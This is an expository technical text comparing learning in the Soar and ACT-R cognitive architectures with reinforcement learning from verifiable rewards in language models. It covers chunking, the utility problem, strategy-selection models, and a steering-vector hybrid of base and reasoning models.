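The manual's running example has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. At the start, six operators are possible, since each block can go onto either of the other two. The manual's program marks them all as indifferent and picks one at random. If a programmer deleted those marks, all six operators would still be acceptable, but nothing would rank them, so the decision procedure would return all six as tied.

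Soar then creates a substate, a new problem-solving context whose goal is to resolve the impasse. The substate links to the original state and lists the tied operators. Inside it, Soar runs the same decision cycle with different operators, each evaluating one of the six moves on a simulated copy of the blocks. The programmer has marked these evaluation operators indifferent, because otherwise they would tie too and Soar would create another substate within the first.

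Suppose Soar first tries moving A onto B. The program tests whether the moved block is where the goal requires it, with everything underneath already in place. A is on B as required, but B is not yet on C, so the move fails. Soar next tries moving B onto C. C is already on the table, where it belongs, so the move passes, and a rule marks the real operator for that move as best. That preference belongs to the original state, so it is a result of the substate. The decision procedure can now select a single operator, so Soar moves B onto C and deletes the substate without evaluating the remaining four moves.

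Chunking then turns the episode into a new rule. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, proposed it as a general way to acquire rules from experience with goals. Soar starts from the result, finds the rule that produced it and looks at the facts that rule tested. If a fact existed only in the substate, such as the imagined position, Soar traces it back to the rule that created it. If a fact belonged to the original state, it becomes a condition of the new rule. Soar then replaces particular blocks with variables. In this case, the new rule, or chunk, would be:

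*If an operator would move block x onto block y, y is on the table, and the goal requires x on y and y on the table, mark that operator as best.*

Block A is missing from the chunk because nothing that led to the result depended on it. The chunk also contains nothing from the failed trial. On the next decision, A has to go onto B, which now sits on C. The chunk doesn't match, so Soar reaches another tie and learns a second chunk with conditions for a third block. From then on, it can build any three-block tower from blocks on the table without an impasse, whatever the blocks are named.

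Soar creates a chunk only when reasoning in the substate resolves the impasse. In the manual's example, a child throws block A out of a window while the program is deliberating, so the choice becomes irrelevant and Soar creates no chunk. Laird adds that Soar does not chunk when the substate's decisions relied on numeric preferences, because the same reasoning might produce a different result next time.

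Chunking makes it hard to separate acquiring rules from ordering them, since the chunk above is a new rule that only states a preference among existing operators. Chunking also adds nothing that the program could not already have worked out. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of a book by the computer scientist Steven Minton, describes this as a limit of the whole family of methods, which restate existing knowledge in a form that is faster to use. There is a similar debate about whether RLVR expands a language model's coverage.

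### Production compilation in ACT-R

ACT-R can make new rules without an impasse through production compilation, which merges two rules that acted one after the other. Suppose one rule matches 3x = 21 and starts a memory lookup for 21 divided by 3, and the next takes the result, 7, and writes x = 7. The compiled rule matches 3x = 21 and writes x = 7 without the lookup. ACT-R cannot merge two rules if the second depends on the result of a visual or auditory search started by the first, because that result may be different next time.

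A chunk in Soar can summarize a long stretch of reasoning and takes full effect at once. A compiled rule in ACT-R covers two steps, though later compilations can merge it with others, and it has to compete with the rules it came from. In current versions of ACT-R, the new rule's utility starts at 0 by default and moves toward the utility of the first rule in the pair each time the same pair recreates it. If that first rule has a utility of 10 and the learning rate is 0.2, the new rule's utility goes from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9. A bad chunk can therefore change Soar's behavior after a single episode, whereas ACT-R starts using a new rule gradually and can learn from reward that the rule is poor.

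### Learning numeric preferences

Soar later gained reinforcement learning as well, which adjusts the numbers in numeric preferences. The value Q of an operator in a given state is the sum of the numbers that all matching rules assign to it. According to the manual's chapter on reinforcement learning, one of the two available updates, called Sarsa, changes that value by

δ = α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

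The symbols mean the same as in Q-learning, except that a′ is the operator Soar selects next, not the one with the highest value. Soar divides δ equally among the rules that contributed to Q(s, a).

In the manual's example, two rules give an operator values of 2.3 and −1, which add up to 1.3. Soar applies the operator, receives a reward of 1 and selects a next operator worth 0.5. With the default settings of α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, δ is 0.3 × (1 + 0.45 − 1.3) = 0.045. Soar adds half of δ to each rule's value, giving 2.3225 and −0.9775.

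Soar's *Part VI*, a tutorial chapter, shows the effect on behavior with an agent that earns 1 for moving right and loses 1 for moving left. Both preferences start at 0. One move right raises that preference to 0.3, and a second would raise it to 0.51. By default the agent takes the higher-valued move 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random, so it still goes left on about 5 percent of runs. A larger example, measuring water with two jugs, needs 144 rules to cover every combination of action and water level. That agent reaches a nearly optimal strategy after about five runs.

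Soar uses these numbers only when the other preferences have not settled the choice. Laird points out that a programmer can therefore write rules that make a robot reject any move toward a collision, however large the reward for speed. RLVR has no such separation, because it updates the same weights that hold whatever caution the model has already learned.

### When learning slows a system down

A learned rule saves search when it applies, but the program has to test the rule's conditions even when it doesn't. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) stated in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that using such knowledge must save more computation in total than checking whether it applies takes. Suppose a rule takes 1 millisecond to test, applies in one situation out of 100 and saves 50 milliseconds each time it applies. It saves an average of 0.5 milliseconds per situation but takes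 1 millisecond to test, so learning it slows the program down. Researchers call this the utility problem. Utility here means a rule's net saving in computation, not ACT-R's estimate of how well using the rule turns out.

Minton's first remedy was MORRIS, a program that saved a piece of a plan only if it came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem (*Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, 1985). His later system, PRODIGY, generated rules from its successes and failures, simplified them, tracked how much time each one took and saved, and discarded those that took more than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 percent of its rules. On tasks in block stacking, robot navigation and job scheduling, those rules made it two to three times faster, and almost as fast as it was with hand-written rules.

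Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other. Zito-Wolf doubts that this means learning from failure is better in general, because PRODIGY examined successes under tighter restrictions. He also notes that useless rules could distort the monitor's estimates if it credited them with some of the savings that good rules produced.

Soar kept every chunk. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) measured the consequences on eight tasks by comparing the number of actions Soar's rules carried out and the time spent on matching before and after chunking.

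| Task | Actions fell by a factor of | Time per action rose by a factor of | Overall speedup | Chunks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 10 |
| Water jug | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 11 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Farmer | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 14 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.99 | 11 |
| Grid | 13.5 | 17 | 0.85 | 14 |
| 2-Queens | 5.2 | 17 | 0.32 | 3 |
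| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 | 5 |

Chunking cut the number of actions in every task, but in the last four, matching slowed so much that Soar took longer overall. On the magic square, five chunks made Soar four times slower. These four were the only such cases the researchers found among several dozen Soar tasks.

This happened because of how the programmers had described the tasks. In the grid task, a chunk might contain a series of conditions such as "x connects to y" and "y connects to z." Each point has up to four neighbors, and the matcher has to try every combination. On a large grid, it explores 256 four-step paths to reach only 25 destinations. Soar had once done this search deliberately and could have used its knowledge to guide it. Now the search happened inside the matcher, where that knowledge couldn't cut it short.

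Tambe and colleagues proposed allowing each attribute only one value. A point then has one neighbor above it, one below, one to the left and one to the right, and a chunk describes a single path. The work of matching a chunk grows only in proportion to its number of conditions, but each chunk also covers fewer situations. On a five-by-five grid, Soar needed 142 restricted chunks to cover what 17 unrestricted ones did. Even so, time per action only roughly doubled with restricted chunks, while it increased ninefold with unrestricted ones. According to *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, this restriction provides a guarantee that PRODIGY's methods could not, because a rule that survives filtering can still take more work than the problem solving that produced it.

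Training doesn't slow a language model's computation of each token, because the model doesn't match against a list of learned rules. But its learned habits can make its answers longer without improving them enough to justify the extra computation. If a model spends 200 tokens checking its result on every problem, and the check corrects one answer in 50, it uses 10,000 tokens per corrected answer. RLVR doesn't penalize those extra tokens unless developers include length in the reward.

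### Does a language model have impasses?

A language model always produces a next token, even when the two leading candidates are almost equal, because ordinary sampling has no "undecided" outcome. The closest Soar equivalent is an agent with a numeric preference for every operator. Soar also treats a numeric preference as a statement of indifference, so the agent never reaches a tie. It always picks an operator without opening a substate to decide which is better.

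A program outside the model could still use the probabilities as a warning. The usual measure is entropy, which is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and about 0.08 bits when their probabilities are 99 and 1 percent. If entropy rose above a threshold, the program could stop, sample several continuations from each candidate and compare them, much as Soar's substate compares moves.

But entropy over tokens is a poor measure of uncertainty over strategies. An even split between "so" and "therefore" has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does an even split between "induction" and "contradiction," although only the second choice determines how the proof continues. Sampling longer continuations and grouping them by strategy would remove the differences in wording, but it would not show whether an even split between strategies means that either would do or that the model lacks the information to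 choose. Soar represents the first case as indifference and the second as a tie. For a language model, a researcher would have to run both strategies to the end many times and compare their success rates.

Low entropy doesn't prove knowledge either, since a model can put 99 percent of its probability on induction where induction cannot work. Soar has the same weakness. Its impasses reveal missing or contradictory knowledge but not mistaken knowledge, because a wrong preference settles a choice as easily as a right one.

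Reasoning models also produce words such as "wait" and then reconsider what they have written. This resembles a substate because the model stops advancing the solution to reason about it, and the new text changes what it is likely to do next. However, the model chooses "wait" by the same sampling process as any other word. It may write the word when nothing is in doubt and omit it when two approaches are nearly tied. It also reconsiders in the same running text as the solution, so any bad idea it produces there stays in its context, whereas Soar deletes everything in a substate except its results. Experiments that insert such words could test whether they improve reasoning or merely accompany it.

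Fan and Lan make a similar argument about the software around language models. In their account, a specific kind of failure in Soar opens a protected context, the context returns a specific kind of result, and Soar compiles that result into a rule along with the conditions that made it valid. They argue that retrying or reflecting without the separate context and the compilation step reproduces only part of this process. An agent that lacks these parts may change its files or plans based on a wrong diagnosis, or save a lesson without recording when it applies.

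The best reply is that Fan and Lan themselves found most of the links in working systems. PALADIN classifies tool errors and retrieves a recovery action for each type. Shepherd lets an agent branch from a saved point and return to it. Reflexion and AgentHER use past failures to change later behavior. Other systems, including KnowNo and UALA, use uncertainty to decide when to ask for help or use a tool. None of the systems reviewed combines all of Soar's links, but such gaps can close quickly. Fan and Lan had listed the management of learned skills as another missing combination until they found that GraSP already had the whole chain. Their suggestion that completing Soar's chain would improve performance is only a hypothesis, which would fail if agents misdiagnosed their failures or kept repeating them.

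A second reply is that a model could learn when to stop and think without any explicit signal of a tie, because RLVR rewards reconsidering where that leads to more right answers. This training might serve much of the same purpose as an impasse, with weight updates taking the place of chunking. But chunking keeps only the conditions that contributed to the result, while the common version of RLVR reinforces every token in a successful attempt. RLVR also gives an auditor no equivalent of a Soar program's log, which can show each impasse, the operators that tied and the chunk that resolved it.

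## A mathematical model of reinforcement learning as strategy choice

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that RLVR improves a language model much as utility learning improves an ACT-R model, by changing which strategy it picks. In their account, the language model chooses a strategy, which they call a reasoning pattern, for each question and uses it to produce an answer. Training changes π(r), the probability of choosing strategy r, but not p(r), the probability that strategy r produces a right answer.

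RLVR also updates the weights that a model uses to carry out a strategy, so whether p(r) stays constant is an empirical question.

### Strategies before and after training

Chen and colleagues based the assumption on experiments with three kinds of task. In Easy Countdown, a model has to reach a target by adding and subtracting numbers from a list, such as making 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7. In Long Arithmetic, it has to evaluate a long expression with nested parentheses. The researchers created Difficult Math by taking competition problems from the MATH benchmark and changing the numbers to make 32 versions of each. One problem involves sharing coins equally among bags, and another involves counting the possible whole-number lengths of a triangle's third side.

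For Countdown and arithmetic, they used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to answer in the right format, using 1,560 examples for Countdown and 128 for arithmetic, then ran RLVR for 5,000 steps on Countdown and 2,600 on arithmetic. For the math problems, they compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version of it that other researchers had trained by RLVR.

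They then sorted the answers by strategy. For arithmetic, they used the number of lines of working, counting one or two lines as one strategy, three or four as the next, and so on. For the other tasks, they used a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, to describe the strategies in a sample of answers from before RLVR and assign every answer to one. In Countdown, for example, one strategy is to start with the largest numbers and adjust with smaller ones, and another is to look for a pairing that gives the target directly. The Countdown results come from 64 answers to each of 256 questions.

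After RLVR, the models used the more successful strategies more often. The arithmetic model converged on answers of one or two lines. On the triangle problem, only the most successful strategy became more common. Results were similar on four other math tasks and in a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models, although that comparison used only one question per task.

To measure success separately from choice, Chen and colleagues took partial answers that the model had written before RLVR, each long enough to show its strategy, and had the models from before and after RLVR continue them. Any difference in accuracy should then reflect how well the models carried out the strategy rather than which strategy they tend to choose. In Countdown, the success rates barely changed. Across all the tasks, the researchers describe the rates as "sometimes" nearly unchanged in one place and "mostly"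 stable in another. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, a revised version of the paper, calls the rates "relatively stable" and traces the change in strategies to a small set of critical tokens.

This method may make success look more constant than it is. The opening contains part of the work, so a longer opening leaves the trained model less to do differently. If RLVR trained the model to set up its equations more carefully, the test would not detect that improvement wherever the older model had already written the setup.

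### The optimal mix of strategies

RLVR often includes a penalty for drifting away from the model's habits at the start of training. If π_ref(r) is the starting share of strategy r, and each success rate is fixed, training tries to maximize

Σ π(r) · [p(r) − β · ln(π(r)/π_ref(r))]

The first term is average accuracy. The second is the penalty, and β sets its strength. At the best mix, shifting a little probability from one strategy to another cannot improve the total. That requires p(r) − β · ln(π(r)/π_ref(r)) to have the same value for every strategy. Solving for π(r) gives

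π(r) = π_ref(r) · exp(p(r)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

ACT-R chooses a rule with probability proportional to exp(U/t), where U is the rule's utility and t is the temperature. The formula above has the same form, with the success rate as the utility and β as the temperature, but it also includes the factor π_ref(r). Since π_ref(r) · exp(p(r)/β) equals exp((p(r) + β · ln π_ref(r))/β), the model's starting preference for a strategy acts as a fixed adjustment to that strategy's utility. If the model starts with no preference among strategies, the two formulas are identical.

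Suppose a model has three strategies and rarely uses the best one:

| Strategy | Success rate | Starting share | Optimal share at β = 0.1 | Optimal share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.8 | 5% | 34% | 80% |
| Second-best | 0.6 | 70% | 65% | 20% |
| Worst | 0.3 | 25% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The second-best strategy starts with 14 times the best strategy's share. At β = 0.1, this offsets a success-rate advantage of up to 0.1 × ln 14, or about 0.26. The best strategy's advantage is only 0.2, so the second-best strategy keeps the larger share at the optimum. At β = 0.05, the larger starting share offsets only 0.13, so the best strategy has the larger share at the optimum. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical value of β in practice, and at that value the optimum uses the best strategy essentially every time.

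Although the formula is the same, the two temperatures work differently. ACT-R's noise affects every choice the model makes, whereas β acts only during training, and a user can set the finished model's sampling temperature independently. Starting preferences also last longer under RLVR, because π_ref keeps influencing the optimum however long training continues, while in ACT-R experience gradually replaces a rule's initial utility.

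### When the second-best strategy holds back the best

The optimum does not show how training gets there or how long it takes. To study this, Chen and colleagues remove the β term and give each strategy its own adjustable score, which a softmax turns into shares. If training takes very small steps in the direction that most increases accuracy, each score changes at the rate

π(r) · (p(r) − A)

where A is the model's current average accuracy. The first factor is there because a model learns about a strategy only when it tries it. The second compares the strategy's success with the average, much as the group calculation in RLVR compares each attempt's reward with the mean.

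In the example, A is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.535. The best strategy's score rises at a rate of 0.05 × 0.265, or about 0.013. The second-best strategy's score rises at 0.70 × 0.065, or about 0.046, over three times as fast. Shares depend on the differences between scores, so the best strategy's share falls at first even though its score is rising.

Average accuracy still improves during this time because the worst strategy is losing share quickly, so the problem isn't visible from the accuracy curve alone. If the equations are run forward from these numbers, the best strategy's share drops to just over 4.5 percent and returns to 5 percent only when the second-best has about 90 percent. Once average accuracy passes 0.6, the second-best strategy is below average, so its score starts to fall and the best strategy takes over.

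Chen and colleagues call this delay the entanglement stage. It occurs when the second-best strategy succeeds more often than the model's initial average and all worse strategies succeed less often than that average. Training is faster if the initial average is higher than the success rate of every strategy except the best. In the example, swapping the starting shares of the top two strategies raises the average to 0.665, and the best strategy gains share from the start. Chen and colleagues prove that in this faster case, the combined share of all strategies except the best falls below any small amount ε within a time proportional to 1/ε.

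Their theorem for the slower regime gives a very loose upper limit on the waiting time, and this limit can grow faster than exponentially as the best strategy's starting share shrinks. In the example, the theorem guarantees that average accuracy will pass 0.6 within about 10^75 units of training time, while solving the equations numerically gives about 60. The better evidence for a delay comes from the researchers' simulation and from their arithmetic experiments, in which models with different fine-tuning data either converged quickly or struggled at first.

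The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to fine-tune on examples of good strategies before RLVR. Chen and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, this moves each strategy's share toward its share in the examples. If the examples use the three strategies 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, fine-tuning brings accuracy to 0.64. Because this is above the second-best strategy's 0.6, RLVR can then raise accuracy quickly toward 0.8.

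The revised paper extends the analysis to training in which the reward comes from the model's own internal feedback instead of a checker. Such training can improve performance at first and then degrade it. The formula for the optimum suggests that this happens because, with internal feedback in place of p(r), training favors whichever strategy scores highest on that feedback, even if another is right more often.

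### Estimating values and adjusting choices

ACT-R learns a value for each rule and derives its choices from those values. As Gall and Frühwirth explain, a rule's utility gradually approaches the average reward that the rule receives. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and time does not count, the average rate of change is

α · π(r) · (p(r) − U(r))

where α is the learning rate. This looks much like the rate for Chen and colleagues' learner, which belongs to a family of methods called policy gradient because they adjust the choice probabilities directly. The important difference is that ACT-R compares a strategy's success with its own current estimate, while the policy-gradient learner compares it with the average over all strategies.

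ACT-R therefore stops adjusting once its estimates are accurate. In the example, the utilities settle around 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.1, ACT-R then uses the best strategy about 88 percent of the time and the second-best about 12 percent. It does not shift further toward the best strategy because the noise added to utilities keeps the choice from becoming deterministic, as *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) describes. By contrast, the policy-gradient learner keeps raising the best strategy's score, because that strategy remains above average as long as any other is still sometimes chosen.

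The policy-gradient learner approaches 80 percent accuracy by concentrating on a single strategy, compared with about 77 percent for ACT-R. But ACT-R keeps trying the second-best strategy on about one problem in eight, so it can detect whether that strategy starts to work better. A model that almost never tries an alternative gets little evidence about it and may also lose coverage. Keeping β above zero slows this concentration by preserving some of the model's original variety.

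ACT-R's utilities can also be misleading when a solver tends to use different strategies on easy and hard problems. Suppose the solver uses induction mainly on hard problems, where induction works 40 percent of the time and algebra would work 20 percent. It uses algebra mainly on easy problems, where algebra works 90 percent of the time. Algebra will end up with a much higher utility, even though induction is the better choice for hard problems. A modeler can prevent this by writing separate rules for the two kinds of problem. The common version of RLVR avoids this error by comparing attempts at the same problem, if the model tries both strategies on it.

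Chen and colleagues' model has only one choice per attempt, so it does not have to divide credit among moves. Real attempts contain many choices, and ACT-R gives more credit to the rules that fire last in a successful attempt, because it subtracts the time between a rule's firing and the reward from the credit that rule receives.

The same subtraction also misassigns blame when an attempt fails. Suppose two rules each have a utility of 10, and a failed attempt ends with a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, a rule that acted 2 seconds before the end drops to 7.6, and one that acted 12 seconds before the end drops to 5.6. The earlier rule loses more even if the later one made the mistake. The common version of RLVR would give both moves the same negative advantage, reducing the probability of each. This does not identify the mistake either, but it does not systematically favor late moves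 over early ones.

### Does each strategy's success rate stay constant?

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tests the assumption most directly. It used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 11, so that 7 + 5 = 1, and renamed the numbers in every problem so that the model could not rely on familiar sums. In evaluation problems, the model gets a starting number and a series of steps and must find the result. In inversion problems, it must find the starting number from the steps and the result.

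The researchers trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One learned only forward reasoning, which applies the steps in order and suits evaluation problems. Another learned only backward reasoning, which undoes the steps from last to first and suits inversion problems. The third learned both strategies. All three trained on problems of two to five steps before RLVR on problems of six to nine steps.

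The versions with only one strategy had no choice to make, so any change in their accuracy reflects skill. On problems of six to nine steps, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found:

| Strategy and problem type | Accuracy before RLVR | Accuracy after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Backward, evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Forward, evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward, inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |

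The success rate stayed roughly constant in three of the four cases. But in one of those it was already near 100 percent, and in the other two it was close to the 9 percent expected from guessing among 11 answers. In the fourth case, where the strategy worked some of the time, its success rate more than doubled.

The gain depended on how hard the RLVR problems were. When the researchers used problems of two to five steps instead, backward reasoning on the longer inversion problems got worse, falling to 25.6 percent. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues saw little change in skill on Countdown, if their RLVR problems were no harder than those in the fine-tuning examples.

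The version with both strategies went from 47.0 to 95.7 percent accuracy. It learned which strategy to use within about 40 training steps, and much of its improvement in skill came later. If it had chosen perfectly but had only the initial skill of the single-strategy versions, its accuracy would have been about 68 percent, the average of 38.9 and 97.1. By this estimate, better selection accounts for about 21 points of the gain and better execution for about 28. This makes it doubtful that selection was the larger cause of the gain on the longer problems, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues believe. The estimate is rough because the mixed version's initial skill may have differed from that of the single-strategy versions.

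*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the opposite order. Models first became more reliable at routine steps such as calculation and formatting, and later gains came mostly from exploring high-level plans. One possible reason for the difference is that Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had already practiced both strategies in a fixed format. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, treats the dispute over selection and genuine improvement as unresolved and suggests that the answer may depend partly on when researchers measure.

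Some evidence favors selection, but less directly. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's output distribution without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The model could still make fewer errors, so this does not establish that success rates are constant. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that search for information to answer questions. It combined the search strategy of one model with the reasoning of another, using models from before and after training. All four combinations scored within noise of each other (about 4 percentage points on roughly 80 questions), so the test could not show whether choice or execution mattered more.

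### One winner, or one for each problem?

Chen and colleagues' formula applies to each question separately, so different strategies can win on different questions. Their experiments could hardly show this because each math task used variations of a single problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did observe it in their mixed model, which learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems. When they made 75 or 90 percent of the training problems evaluation problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. A researcher who counted strategies without separating the problem types would have wrongly concluded that RLVR had made the model favor forward reasoning in general.

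This kind of matching does not always happen. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) examined models that could solve math problems by writing Python code or by reasoning in ordinary language. During training, the models switched almost entirely to language. Their performance improved on two sets of competition problems, where language had worked better at the outset, but fell on the Minerva benchmark, where code had worked better. The researchers hypothesize that the loss of code caused the decline.

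The mathematical model cannot produce this result by itself, because it gives every question its own set of scores. A neural network uses the same weights for all questions, so a preference learned on one kind of problem can spread to another. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) starts from Chen and colleagues' finding that trained models converge on a few successful strategies, and proposes training a model to pick the right strategy for each problem.

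### What counts as a strategy

Both the assumption and the evidence for it depend on how researchers divide answers into strategies. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could tell forward from backward reasoning with a simple program because they had taught the model both formats. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to label strategies for everything except arithmetic, and they acknowledge that the precision of its labels needs further validation.

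DeepSeek-V3 was told to define exactly five categories from answers written before RLVR, then to place every answer in one of them. If RLVR had produced a new strategy, DeepSeek-V3 would have put it in an existing category. The experiments therefore cannot rule out that training creates strategies.

Some labels may also depend on whether the answer was right. The characteristic phrases of direct pairing, a Countdown strategy, include "this works perfectly" and "directly gives us the target." A model is more likely to write these after it has found a solution, so part of direct pairing's high success rate may come from how DeepSeek-V3 identified the strategy.

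A broad label can also hide selection. If "algebra" covers both a careful and a careless method, and RLVR makes the careful one more common, the success rate of algebra will rise even though neither method has changed. Narrower labels would show this as a change in choice. At the extreme, if every distinct text counts as its own strategy, each one is always right or always wrong, so success rates are constant by definition.

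Chen and colleagues' formula then makes a very different prediction. When β is small, training removes the wrong texts and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. In the three-strategy example, the shares become proportional to 0.05 × 0.8, 0.70 × 0.6 and 0.25 × 0.3, or about 7, 79 and 14 percent. The best strategy's share rises only from 5 to about 7 percent, because the model has learned to avoid the mistakes in all three strategies.

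Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of these predictions. Their mixed model initially chose between the two strategies about equally. On inversion problems, the single-strategy versions were right 38.9 percent of the time with backward reasoning and 10.7 percent with forward reasoning. Keeping only the correct texts would therefore leave about 78 percent using backward reasoning and 22 percent using forward reasoning. The trained model instead used backward reasoning almost every time, as the formula predicts when it treats each strategy as a unit. The prediction held even though the theory assumes a constant success rate for backward reasoning and the actual rate changed.

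## A hybrid model that separates when to reason from how

RLVR can change both which moves a model chooses and how well it carries them out. To isolate the choice, researchers can freeze a base model's weights and control only which kind of move it makes next. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a hybrid of two models. The base model writes the answer while a reasoning model trained from the same base processes the same text. The reasoning model's activity determines which kind of move the base model makes at certain points. If the hybrid scores nearly as well as the reasoning model, training probably taught mostly when to use moves that the base model could already make.

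The final version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that the hybrids closed about 76 percent of the gap between base models and models trained by reinforcement learning. They closed only 11 percent of the gap for models trained by distillation, that is, by imitating another model's reasoning.

### Sorting sentences into moves

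As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Similar kinds of text tend to produce similar activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for recurring patterns in them by compressing each activation into a few scores and then reconstructing it:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

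Here x is the activation. W_enc gives each of the autoencoder's features a score, and TopK keeps the three highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec holds one direction per feature, a list of numbers as long as the activation. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's score, plus the constant b_dec. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂. Since only three features can contribute to each reconstruction, each feature has to capture something that many activations share.

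Researchers usually give these autoencoders thousands of features to find narrow concepts, but Venhoff and colleagues used only 5 to 15 so that each feature would cover a broad kind of sentence. Their data came from reasoning models' answers to 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering subjects from physics to law. They split the answers into about 430,000 sentences and averaged the activations within each one. A language model, o4-mini, then read examples for each feature and gave the feature a title, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Self-Checking."

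The categories are fairly stable, since 93.3 percent of the features matched when the researchers retrained the autoencoders from different random seeds. It is less clear whether the categories are distinct. The researchers first compared the features' directions, but these were almost parallel in every autoencoder they tried. They then asked another language model whether the written descriptions referred to different functions, although two descriptions can differ even if the sentences behind them overlap.

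### Making the base model perform a move

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a program adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes how to compute one for backtracking. A model writes many solutions, and GPT-4o marks the sentences that backtrack. The researchers average the activations linked to those sentences and subtract the average over all sentences. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (1.4, 0.2) for backtracking sentences and (1.0, 0.5) for all sentences, the vector would be (0.4, −0.3).

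Venhoff and colleagues fitted their vectors by training instead. The reasoning model first answered 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The base model then processed each answer, and at every position the program compared the base model's top choice for the next token with the token the reasoning model had written. Where the two differed, the program labeled the position with the autoencoder's highest-scoring feature, computed from the reasoning model's activation. It then kept the base model's weights frozen and adjusted that feature's vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token.

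The adjusted activation is

h + α(h, c) · V_c

where h is the base model's activation, c is the category and V_c is its vector. A small network reads h and sets the strength α, which cannot be negative. In a 32-billion-parameter model whose activations have 5,120 numbers, 15 vectors contain 76,800 adjustable numbers, and the strength network has about 2.6 million. Together they amount to less than 0.01 percent of the model's size.

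The finished hybrid repeats these steps as it writes:

1. Both models read the text so far. If they favor the same next token, the base model writes it.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's activation to a category.
3. The program adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, and the base model chooses a token.

In one example, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The unsteered base model fails. The hybrid first gets 1, writes that this seems to be an underestimate, and tries particular values. It settles on a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer, 17. The program steers about 12 percent of the tokens, using six categories. The hybrid never proves that 17 is the maximum, but the benchmark checks only the final answer.

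The hybrid model is the closest experimental counterpart to separating conflict resolution from the rules. It imposes a version of a production system's stages from outside. The autoencoder selects a kind of move, the vector triggers it, and the frozen base model carries it out. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil similarly kept their four rules fixed while their program learned the order. The hybrid's separation is less complete, because the vectors change the base model's computation as it carries out a move.

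### Nine pairs of models

The four models trained purely by reinforcement learning come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project and range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The four distilled models learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Training for the ninth, QwQ-32B, combined imitation and reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues tested the hybrids on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, on the 500 competition problems in MATH500, and on 1,000 other competition problems. None of the competition problems were in the vectors' training data.

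The measure of success was gap recovery, the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain. If a base model scores 60 percent, a reasoning model 80 and a hybrid 75, the hybrid has recovered 75 percent of the gap. For QwQ-32B, the figure was about 20 percent. The table shows how often the program steered each base model on MATH500, and the move it triggered most:

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Tokens steered | Most common move, as a share of steered tokens |
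|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% | Announcing the next step of analysis (29%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 12.0% | Self-prompts such as "let me think" (23%) |
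| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 12.9% | Restating the problem (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B (QwQ) | Both | 22.7% | Arithmetic (27%) |

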